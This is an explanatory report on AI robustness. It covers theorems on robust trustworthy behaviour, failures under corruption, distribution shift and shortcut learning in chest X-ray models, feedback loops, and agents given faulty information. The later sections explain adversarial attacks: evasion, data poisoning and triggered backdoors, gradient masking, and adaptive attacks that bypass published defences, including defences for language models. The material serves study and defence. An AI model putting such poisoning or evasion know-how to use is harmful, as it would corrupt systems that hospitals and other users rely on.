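The objection is right only about the word "robust" on its own, because a vague principle can lead to precise commitments. Ferrario treats a system's trustworthiness as a set of documented commitments, tied to its intended use, that specify how, and to what extent, it will meet each requirement over time. If a provider names the machines and the largest loss of detection it will allow, a hospital can check that commitment.

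### Why a fixed margin is too strict

Hornischer proves that almost nothing maintains trustworthy behaviour under every change below a fixed size, although requiring this is an obvious way to make the principle precise.

Hornischer's example is a model that reads handwritten digits. An image is a list of pixel values, and d(s, s′) is the distance between two images s and s′. For a given margin ε, such as 0.1, the model shows a behaviour robustly on s if it shows the same behaviour on every realistic image s′ with d(s, s′) < ε. A behaviour is trustworthy only if the model shows it robustly on every image where it occurs. Hornischer also assumes that realistic images form a path-connected space, which means that any realistic image can be changed continuously into any other without becoming unrealistic along the way.

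Suppose that classifying an image as a 2 is trustworthy behaviour, and that a model classifies an image of a 2 as a 2 but does not classify an image of a 7 as a 2.

1. Morph the 2 gradually into the 7 and save the images s₀, s₁, …, s_N along the way, where s₀ is the 2 and s_N is the 7. With enough images, each lies less than ε from the next. If the path is 12 units long, for example, 121 equal steps are enough.
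2. The model reads s₀ as a 2. Because this behaviour is trustworthy, the model also reads every realistic image within ε of s₀ as a 2, including s₁.
3. The same reasoning applied to s₁ shows that the model reads s₂ as a 2, and so on along the path.
4. After N steps, the model reads the 7 as a 2, which contradicts the starting assumption.

So a behaviour is trustworthy only if the model shows it on every image or on none. A model that labels every image a 2 meets this condition. Requiring answers to be correct as well as stable does not help much, because a model that is right about one image would then have to be right about all of them.

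The proof depends on the chain of small steps. A model could robustly classify every 2 as a 2 if each one lay further than ε from every other digit, with no realistic image in between. But people do write digits that could be a 2 or a 7, and lungs vary gradually from healthy to diseased.

### The main theorem

Hornischer's second theorem requires some basic logic and four principles that look reasonable, but not a connected space, a distance or even a definition of robustness.

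- Factivity: if the model shows a behaviour robustly on an input, then it shows that behaviour on that input.
- Robustness: if a behaviour is trustworthy, the model shows it robustly wherever it shows it.
- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, then there is an input on which it is robustly absent. For example, there should be some image, such as a clear 2, that the model robustly does not read as a 7.
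- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the fact that nobody can trick the model into it with a small change. On a given input, this means that the model either already shows the behaviour or robustly does not.

The last principle is named after sentences like "it is raining, but I don't know it", which can be true even though nobody can know them.

Together, the principles imply that trustworthy behaviour has no decision boundary, meaning no point where a small change to the input switches the behaviour on or off. Suppose that reading an image as a 7 is trustworthy, and that the model does not read image s as a 7 but would after a small change. Someone can therefore trick the model at s. By Moore-closure, being impossible to trick is also trustworthy behaviour, and it is absent at s. By Countermodels, it must then be robustly absent at some image t.

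This means that two claims hold robustly at t: the model does not read the image as a 7, and this failure is not robust. Because the first claim holds robustly, the failure is robust. But by Factivity the second claim is true, so the failure is not robust. This is a contradiction, so s cannot exist. Trustworthy behaviour is therefore robustly absent wherever it is absent. By the Robustness principle, it is also robustly present wherever it is present, so there can be no boundary between the two.

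The proof adapts a puzzle that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963: if people could know every truth, they would already know every truth. Hornischer replaces knowledge with robustness.

### Three notions of robustness

To avoid the result, someone has to give up a principle, and the choice depends on what "robust" means. Hornischer compares three notions.

Uniform robustness uses one fixed margin ε for all inputs, as in the digit proof. If every robust behaviour counts as trustworthy, uniform robustness satisfies all four principles, so trustworthy behaviour cannot have a boundary. Hornischer concludes that uniform robustness is too strong for all but the simplest tasks.

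Non-uniform robustness requires only that each input have some margin, however small. A clear 2 might have a wide margin and a scrawl a tiny one. This allows useful behaviour but also allows Countermodels, and it is too weak a requirement. For example, a stop-sign detector might answer "yes" when its score exceeds 0.9, with a score that varies continuously with the pixels, as in typical neural networks. If the score is 0.91, a small enough change to the pixels will keep it above 0.9. Every such detector is therefore robust in this sense in its "yes" answers, however poor its training. The margin could even be smaller than the computer's numerical precision.

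Probabilistic robustness replaces the sharp margin with a random draw of images, in which those close to s are more likely than distant ones. A behaviour is robust on s if its probability in the draw exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7. Full Factivity fails because a system can show a behaviour on most of an image's neighbours but not on the image itself. But the theorem needs only a weaker version of Factivity, so another principle must still be rejected.

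Hornischer gives an example with two inputs, a and b, and a threshold of 2/3. The model shows the behaviour only on a. The behaviour is robust there because a draw from a lands on a with probability 3/4, which is above the threshold. The behaviour is absent on b, but not robustly, because a draw from b lands on each input with probability 1/2, which is below the threshold. Since the behaviour is not robustly absent on either input, Countermodels fails.

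Hornischer considers the probabilistic notion a promising start, but it does not fully solve the digit problem. For an image just inside a smooth boundary, about half the neighbours lie on the other side. With a threshold of 0.7, reading that image as a 2 is therefore not robust, so the behaviour as a whole still fails the test. It would be more workable to require that the model's reading be robust on most images, and to report how many. Testing randomly drawn neighbours is also a poor guide to how the model handles deliberate attacks.

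### Consequences for policy

The theorems rule out a particular guarantee, in which a behaviour must survive small changes on every input where it occurs. They do not show that trustworthy AI is impossible or that robustness should be removed from the lists. The X-ray provider, for example, promises to lose at most three percentage points on four named machines, which limits a rate rather than the change on each image. The digit proof does not apply to this promise because it requires a guarantee that starts afresh at each step, whereas the promise measures every loss from the same starting point.

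The result counts against rules that require a system's output to stay the same under every small change. A regulator could instead ask how many cases lie near a boundary and how the system handles them. For example, a digit reader could answer "unsure" for a band of images wider than ε between the 2s and the 7s. A change smaller than ε could still turn a 2 into "unsure", as the theorem requires, but it could not turn a 2 into a 7. A hospital could use the same design to send borderline X-rays to a radiologist.

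## How do AI systems fail on abnormal inputs?

Researchers call robustness to abnormal inputs natural robustness, to distinguish it from robustness to attacks. The change may be small, such as blur in a photograph, or large, such as a new population of patients. Some abnormal inputs are ordinary to people. *A.I. Robustness*, by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, mentions a Tesla driving system that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

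### Noise and corruption

An image model turns pixel values into a score through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in those layers so that patterns such as edges and textures push the score toward the right answer. Blur removes fine texture, and noise adds texture that isn't part of the object. Either one changes the numbers each layer passes to the next, and if this pushes the final score across the model's threshold, the answer changes.

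For years the main test of this weakness was ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it, applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. A model's score for each corruption is the sum of its error rates at the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network. The average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. Lower is better, and AlexNet's own score is 100, so ResNet-50, a standard model at the time, did better with 76.7.

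By August 2025 the score had fallen to 19.6, which *DINOv3* (2025) reports for a classifier built on the vision model of that name. Part of the improvement comes from models having seen similar distortions in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that recent models learn from huge collections of web images, many of them already blurred or compressed, so ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar inputs. They designed six stranger distortions and tested 58 models on them. One large model classified 99.8% of clean images correctly, but only 45.2% of images rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures and 24.6% of images covered in stickers. These images are hard for people too, and in a laboratory test with 19 participants, the best models matched or beat the best human on most of the distortions.

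### Choosing a measure

Suppose system A classifies 94% of clean images correctly and 81% of blurred ones, while system B scores 90% and 84%. Blur costs A 13 percentage points and B only 6, and B is also better on the blurred images themselves. If a share q of all images is blurred, the overall accuracies in per cent are

A: 94(1 − q) + 81q = 94 − 13q

B: 90(1 − q) + 84q = 90 − 6q

The two are equal when 4 = 7q, so q = 4/7, or about 57%.

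| Share of images blurred | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| 57% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| 80% | 83.6% | 85.2% |

A hospital that blurs one X-ray in 20 should therefore choose A if all errors are equally harmful, even though B is more robust to blur. It might choose B if the blurred images mostly come from very ill patients who can't hold still. The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor guide on its own. Reporting accuracy on both clear and blurred images is more useful, because buyers can then account for their own share of blurred images and how harmful each error would be.

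Published measures conflict in the same way. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which compares how much each model's error rate rises from clean to corrupted images with the rise for AlexNet. On that score, robustness had not improved between AlexNet and ResNet and may have declined. The newer models made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all images. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, the rankings also depend on whether models are compared by total errors or by each model's own loss of accuracy.

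A measure called effective robustness tries to separate the two effects. Ben Braiek and Khomh define it as acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)), where acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracy on the original and the shifted data, and β predicts the second from the first using a large set of other models. A positive value means that the model does better on the shifted data than its accuracy on the original data would suggest. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025), Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues object that measures based on accuracy lack a theoretical justification, and propose a measure that doesn't require the right answers. That would help in a new hospital, where nobody has labelled the images yet.

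### Distribution shift

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the right answer does not, as when a new scanner produces darker images of the same diseases. In a concept shift, that relation changes. For example, during an epidemic of a new disease, a shadow on the lung may no longer indicate the same illness as before.

A shift in the input data can ruin a model's decisions while barely affecting its ability to rank cases. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States and tested them on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. On the Stanford images, one model's average area under the curve (AUC), which measures ranking, fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But its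 sensitivity to pulmonary edema, the share of patients with fluid in the lungs whom it flagged, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one of 121 cases.

Both results can be true because the model uses a fixed threshold. Suppose that at the original hospital sick patients score 0.6, healthy ones score 0.3, and the model flags anything above 0.5. At a new hospital, darker images lower every score by 0.2. Sick patients still score higher than healthy ones, 0.4 against 0.1, so the AUC is unchanged, but the model flags no one because every score is below 0.5.

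Sensitivity sometimes falls less than this. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system whose average AUC was 0.994 on data from its home institution and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals. Its sensitivity at those hospitals averaged 82%, but was only 67% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models applied to a new dataset typically kept their sensitivity but raised more false alarms. The loss in performance depended more on which two datasets were involved than on the type of model. A hospital therefore can't predict whether missed findings or false alarms will increase, and has to check the threshold on its own patients.

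A gap between two test scores can also come from the test data rather than the model. Chapagai and colleagues' model had an average AUC of 0.893 in Hanoi and 0.829 at the NIH for the same ten findings. The likely reason is that the Hanoi labels were better. Five radiologists agreed on them, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. The mix of patients matters too. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) sorts patients at a new hospital by their similarity to those in the development data, and finds that prediction error rises as similarity falls. If a model fails only on the dissimilar patients, the hospital may still be able to use it for the others.

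### Shortcut learning

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions.

1. The training data contain an easy cue, such as the hooks at the edges of some pneumonia X-rays.
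2. Training strengthens any cue that reduces errors, whether or not it has anything to do with disease.
3. The test images come from the same source and contain the same cue, so the model scores well.
4. At another hospital the cue is missing or accompanies a different answer, and the model fails.

A model can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue for disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH. Across both sets, ranking patients only by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. A pneumonia model trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new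 images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

This gap could have had other causes, so Zech and colleagues varied the suspected cue directly, using training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. When both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the model's score rose on its own test set but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the model used a shortcut.

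A shortcut can also be medically sensible. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) estimated how likely each diagnosis was before the patient had an X-ray. When they reweighted the data so that this likelihood no longer predicted the diagnosis, the models did worse. Doctors use such background information too, but they may count it twice if they treat the model's output as independent evidence from the image.

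Larger and newer models still have this problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) discusses a test of 20 pathology models on tissue images from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. The review also cautions that a model may contain information about the centre without that information affecting its answers.

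### Agents with faulty information

An AI agent built on a language model works from a user's request, written procedures, earlier messages and descriptions of its software tools, any of which can be wrong or incomplete. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) tested ten models on 50 tasks, half from a benchmark of professional work and half from a benchmark of software use. It altered one source of information at a time by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error. Every altered task could still be solved, though the agent sometimes had to ask for the missing information.

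The average score fell by 21.8% on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks, compared with unaltered tasks. An earlier test, *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), found a similar average drop of 20.8%. The drops varied much more between models. On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest with clean information, at 88.0, but fell to 47.0, while GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6. By the same calculation as for systems A and B, GPT-5.6-Sol becomes the better choice once about 7% of tasks contain such a fault.

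*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for some kinds of fault. The study tested 15 models with five rewordings of each task, randomly failing tools, and changed data formats. Most models handled the failing tools and new formats almost as well as normal conditions. Rewording the tasks without changing their meaning caused more trouble, and the latest models handled it only modestly better than earlier ones.

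One reason for the difference may be that a failed tool returns an error message, which gives the agent a reason to try again, while a false description gives no such signal. For one model that Xu and colleagues examined closely, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5. They also read the records of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with altered information although it had completed the same task with clean information. In 27 of these runs, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In 13 of the 30, it carried a false value through to its answer.

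These 30 cases come from the model with the largest drop on the professional tasks, so they may not be typical. Xu and colleagues also ran each version of a task only once. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next under identical conditions, so some of the 30 failures might have happened even if the task had not been altered.

### Feedback loops

A system's outputs can also change its later inputs. People make decisions based on a prediction, those decisions affect what happens or what people record, and developers retrain the model on those records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives two medical examples. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the death then confirms the prediction. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital, extra care may keep the patient well,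 and the record then contradicts the prediction.

Researchers express the problem with a quantity called performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ for the size of its error on a case z, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arise once the model is in use. In ordinary training this distribution is fixed, but here it depends on θ, so changing the model also changes the cases on which people judge it.

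Suppose that 40% of a group of patients return to hospital if they get no follow-up visits, and that visits halve this rate. The hospital offers visits to patients whose predicted risk is above 30%.

1. The first model correctly predicts 40%. The hospital offers visits, and only 20% return.
2. Developers retrain on these records, so the second model predicts 20%. The hospital stops the visits, and 40% return.
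3. The third model predicts 40% again, and the cycle repeats.

Each version of the model fits its training data perfectly, but none stays correct for long. Recording which patients received visits would solve the problem, because the model could then learn separate rates for patients with and without visits.

Retraining settles down if the model has only a small influence on the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the analysis to strong influence by assuming that part of the outcome, such as an item's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model. But a model can settle on wrong predictions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender that began without bias. Each recommendation made a positive outcome, such as a click, 20% more likely, and each decision not to recommend made one 20% less likely. After about 10,000 steps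 of retraining, the predictions had settled roughly 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for another. The EU's AI Act has a rule on feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release.

### Better training and local thresholds

Broader training data help when they include the conditions the system will meet. They can also add shortcuts, as the combined data from Mount Sinai and the NIH did, so developers need to check both how many sources they have and whether disease rates differ between them.

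Developers can also add altered copies, such as blurred or rotated images, to the training data. Li and colleagues retrained a model on their own six distortions, and its accuracy on the sticker images rose from 24.6% to 67.4% with almost no loss on clean ones. They did this to show that the images could be classified. They don't recommend it as a remedy, because high accuracy on a distortion used in training is weak evidence of accuracy on a new one. Earlier research that Hendrycks and Dietterich review found that training on one type of blur did not generalize to other types.

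Another approach is to make the model ignore known shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols and hospital routines as possible sources of shortcuts. But a hospital that uses a particular scanner may also treat sicker patients. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore such differences can remove real medical information along with the shortcut.

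When a model still ranks patients well, a new threshold may be enough, but finding the cases needed to set it is difficult. A hospital needs about 100 confirmed cases of edema to estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. At the 2.2% rate in the NIH test set, it would have to label around 4,500 X-rays to find them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and handing over to a person

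A system can compare each input with its training data and reject any that are too different. This is worth doing even if the model reports its uncertainty, because those estimates are unlikely to be dependable on unusual inputs, according to Ben Braiek and Khomh. Such a check should stop a knee X-ray from reaching a chest model. It is much less likely to stop an outdated refund policy from reaching a customer-service agent, because the document looks like any other policy.

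An abstaining system gives no answer when its confidence is low, and usually passes the case to a person. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the flags raised by one of Chapagai and colleagues' models were wrong. Keeping only the half of the flags in which the model was most confident reduced this to 42.1%. By these figures, the other half contained about 170 of the roughly 500 correct flags, so the hospital could not simply discard it.

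This rule also doesn't help patients whom the model fails to flag. The scores can still help these patients, because many missed cases fall just below the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues found that distance from the threshold was better at revealing missed findings than at revealing false flags. This supports sending borderline X-rays to a radiologist, if the hospital has enough radiologists.

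For agents, confidence is a less certain guide. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did. But on one of the two benchmarks, the models had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

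### Monitoring for drift after release

Drift is a distribution shift that develops over time. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) compares the remedy to servicing a car, with the operator tracking the model continuously and sending it back to the developers when its performance drops.

The inputs and the rate of flags are the easiest to track because both are available immediately. A hospital would soon notice if its system had almost stopped flagging edema, but it could not tell from the rate alone whether the model had failed or fewer patients had edema. Monitoring the inputs can miss a concept shift completely. Comparing outputs with confirmed diagnoses gives a clearer answer, but the diagnoses may take months to arrive.

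Retraining on new data is the usual response. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites simulations of events such as the COVID-19 pandemic, in which retrained sepsis-prediction models did better than unchanged ones. Each retraining requires reliable labels and a new validation, which a busy hospital may struggle to provide. The review also cites evidence that, where feedback loops exist, retraining on the full history is more robust than updating with only recent data, possibly because the older records predate the model's influence.

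Feedback loops can make monitoring misleading. A readmission model that prevents readmissions will seem to be getting worse, while a mortality model that leads doctors to withdraw treatment will seem accurate. One solution is to randomly switch off the model's influence and compare outcomes, much as the qXR trial did by showing its alerts only on some days. That is acceptable when the alternative is the ordinary reading queue, but harder to justify when it means withholding care from high-risk patients.

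## How do deliberate attacks work, and how well can systems resist them?

A system that copes with blur, noise and new scanners can still fail when someone deliberately tries to cause an error. Developers can protect image models against small, precisely defined changes, and for some images they can prove that the protection holds. No comparable proof exists for language models, and the best defences so far mainly make attacks take more time and resources.

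### What attackers change and what they know

Attacks on robustness change a system's inputs, its training data or the model itself. NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) also covers the theft of private data.

| What the attacker changes | Usual name | Example with the X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Evasion | Altering the pixels of one image to hide a nodule |
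| Training data | Data poisoning | Adding images of sick patients that carry a small mark and the label "healthy" |
| Model | Model poisoning | Altering the weights before the hospital installs the software |

Evasion happens while the system is in use. The altered input, or adversarial example, often looks the same to a person as the original.

Poisoning happens earlier and can be harder to notice. Some poisoning makes a model worse on all inputs, which shows up in ordinary accuracy tests. Targeted poisoning changes the answer only for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor changes it only when the input contains a trigger, such as the small mark in the table, so a test set without the trigger won't reveal it. The attacker doesn't always need to control the labels. For example, companies that train malware detectors may accept suspicious files from anyone and label them with antivirus software.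 In October 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported joint work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute which suggests that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the system. Keeping the system's details secret gives limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and use the result on the real target, because different models often learn similar decision boundaries. Testers use white-box attacks even when no outsider has the weights, because these attacks give a better idea of the worst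 case.

Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the most effective change. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks or deepfakes. Robustness to ordinary distortions probably gives some protection against attackers like these.

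### Why tiny changes can flip a decision

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and flags the case if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1.

To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.1 to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so all 1000 changes together lower it by 2. If the signs of the changes are random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √1000 × 0.002, or about 0.06.

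An X-ray that scores 1.5 above the threshold would therefore end up 0.5 below it after the attack. Random changes of the same size have less than one chance in 10⁵⁴ of lowering the score by even 1, so good results on noisy images are weak evidence of resistance to attack.

If each input to a linear model can change by at most ε, an attack can move the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Changes of size ε with random signs typically move it by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With four times as many inputs of the same weight, the attack becomes four times as strong but the random changes only twice as strong, so the gap can be large for images, which have many thousands of inputs.

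Neural networks are not linear overall, but many are close to linear over small regions. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, credits Goodfellow and colleagues with showing that linear perturbations are enough to fool deep networks. Their attack calculates how the model's error ℓ changes with each pixel and then takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ).

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and ∇ₓℓ the list of slopes, one for each pixel. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the slopes each time.

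Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why the weights respond to patterns that people can't see. Vassilev and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that models use features which predict the right answer but don't match human perception. If so, adversarial examples are related to the shortcuts that models learn from hooks and scanner marks, except that an attacker deliberately alters the features the model relies on.

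### Adversarial training

Ordinary training makes the average error on the training examples small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case error small:

min over θ of E[ max over z in U(x) of ℓ(θ; z, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an example, y for its correct label, and U(x) for the set of altered versions of x that an attacker is allowed to produce. The inner "max" represents the attacker, and the outer "min" represents the developer.

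1. The developers take a batch of labelled X-rays.
2. For each image, they search U(x) for the version on which the current model does worst, usually with several gradient steps.
3. They adjust the weights to reduce the error on these versions, keeping the original labels.
4. They repeat this with the next batch.

For the linear model, step 2 has an exact answer. The worst version moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training favours weights for which this sum is small. For a deep network, the search finds only an approximate answer, and a model trained against weak attacks may still fail against strong ones. With ten gradient steps per image, each update also takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. The model usually loses some accuracy on unaltered images.

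Choosing U(x) is also difficult. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, call relying on one type of perturbation a major drawback of the standard theory, because it is unrealistic to assume that the type is known in advance. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may fail when someone changes a few pixels completely. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

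Theory also suggests that robust learning is harder than ordinary learning. The best general methods known may need exponentially more examples as the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is, increases. Ashtiani and colleagues show that linear growth is enough if the developer accepts a slightly weaker standard, in which the learner only has to do as well as the best model in the class would do against slightly larger changes. In the simplest case, their method trains against those larger changes and then classifies each new input by majority vote over its close neighbours. It assumes that training finds the best possible model, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

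### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer for a given input. Randomised smoothing provides such proofs for almost any classifier, even on large image datasets. To classify an X-ray, for example, the system makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and gives the most common answer.

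The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Suppose the only two possible answers are "nodule" and "no nodule", and the model gives the more common answer with probability p. The vote then cannot change if the attacker moves the image by less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

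The formula works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The winning class loses votes fastest when the model's decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the movement. If 99% of the cloud lies on one side of such a plane, the cloud's centre is 2.33 standard deviations from the plane and must move that far before the vote is tied. For any other boundary with the same p, the centre must move at least as far to reach a tie.

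Developers have to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, developers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises to about 1.91, but the model has to run 100,000 times for one X-ray.

A radius of 1.16 is also small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Small rotations, stickers and lighting changes can easily exceed this radius, even though a person would still recognise the image.

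The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is correct, so a model that confidently misses a nodule can receive a large radius. It also does not show whether someone poisoned the training data. When the vote is close, the radius shrinks towards zero, so the method is consistent with Hornischer's proof that a useful behaviour cannot have the same margin everywhere.

### Formal verification

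Formal verification uses logic to check every input in a region without testing them one by one. For example, a verifier might either prove that a model gives the same answer for every version of an X-ray in which no pixel changes by more than 1%, or find a counterexample.

Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. When it is known which units are passing numbers on, the network becomes linear and easy to check. But if 300 units could do either, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations. Verifiers such as Reluplex can rule out many combinations at once, but still handle only small networks.

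Faster verifiers carry a range of possible values through the network, but lose precision. If x lies between 0 and 1, a simple range method gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, because it treats the two x's as independent. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to certify a robust network. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that verification is promising but still takes a lot of computation, scales poorly and supports only some types of operation. Verifiers also need checking, because they can have bugs themselves, and a study cited by Talluri found some in three established ones.

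Verifying language models is also difficult because the set of inputs to check is hard to define. For images, "no pixel changes by more than 1%" is easy to state mathematically, but nobody has a workable formula for "every message with the same harmful purpose".

### Defending the training data

Developers can filter out poisoned examples that differ from the rest, or inspect the finished model for signs of a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues report that filtering works better when the attacker supplied a fairly large share of the data, and that many trigger detectors assume the trigger is a fixed pattern. A subtle or changing trigger can therefore escape both. Records of where the data came from, and controls on who can alter them, reduce the opportunity for an attack.

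Some defences against data poisoning also offer a certificate. Suppose developers split the training data into 100 separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Each poisoned example can change at most one model's vote, so if a vote ends 80 to 20, an attacker needs at least 30 poisoned examples to produce a tie. The disadvantage is that each model learns from only 1% of the data.

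### Results on image benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares defended image models using AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. Its main score is robust accuracy, the percentage of images that a model classifies correctly after the attack. The best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attack change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. An undefended model typically scores close to zero.

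In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the most robust model on the CIFAR-10 test has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so the attack succeeds on about a fifth of the images that the model would otherwise get right. The newest of the 98 models for this test dates from 2024. Results are weaker on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 categories. The 30 defended ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison have an average robust accuracy of 46.7%, even though the test allows changes only half as large.

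Even these figures may be too high, because an attack can miss changes that would make the model fail. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that changes only a few pixels and compares it with the standard set of attacks of that kind. Across all the CIFAR-10 models, the new attack succeeded on 455 images that the standard set missed, and the standard set succeeded on 263 that the new attack missed. A developer who used either alone would have overestimated the models' robustness.

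### Why defences fail after passing their authors' tests

Many published defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one research team that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. Talluri writes that the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

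A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the slopes that an attack follows but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the model sees it. Rounding usually erases a tiny change, so the slope appears to be zero and a standard attack fails. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the slopes as if there were none, then push pixels just far enough to round to a different level.

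Randomness can mislead testers in a similar way. Some defences use an image generator to clean up each input, with slightly different results each time. Talluri cites research in which these defences failed once the attackers calculated the gradients correctly and allowed for enough random variation.

Attackers also benefit from acting second. Researchers test a new defence against the attacks they know and then publish it, while an attacker can study the finished defence for as long as necessary. The researchers may also have little desire to break their own work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models, where stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences.

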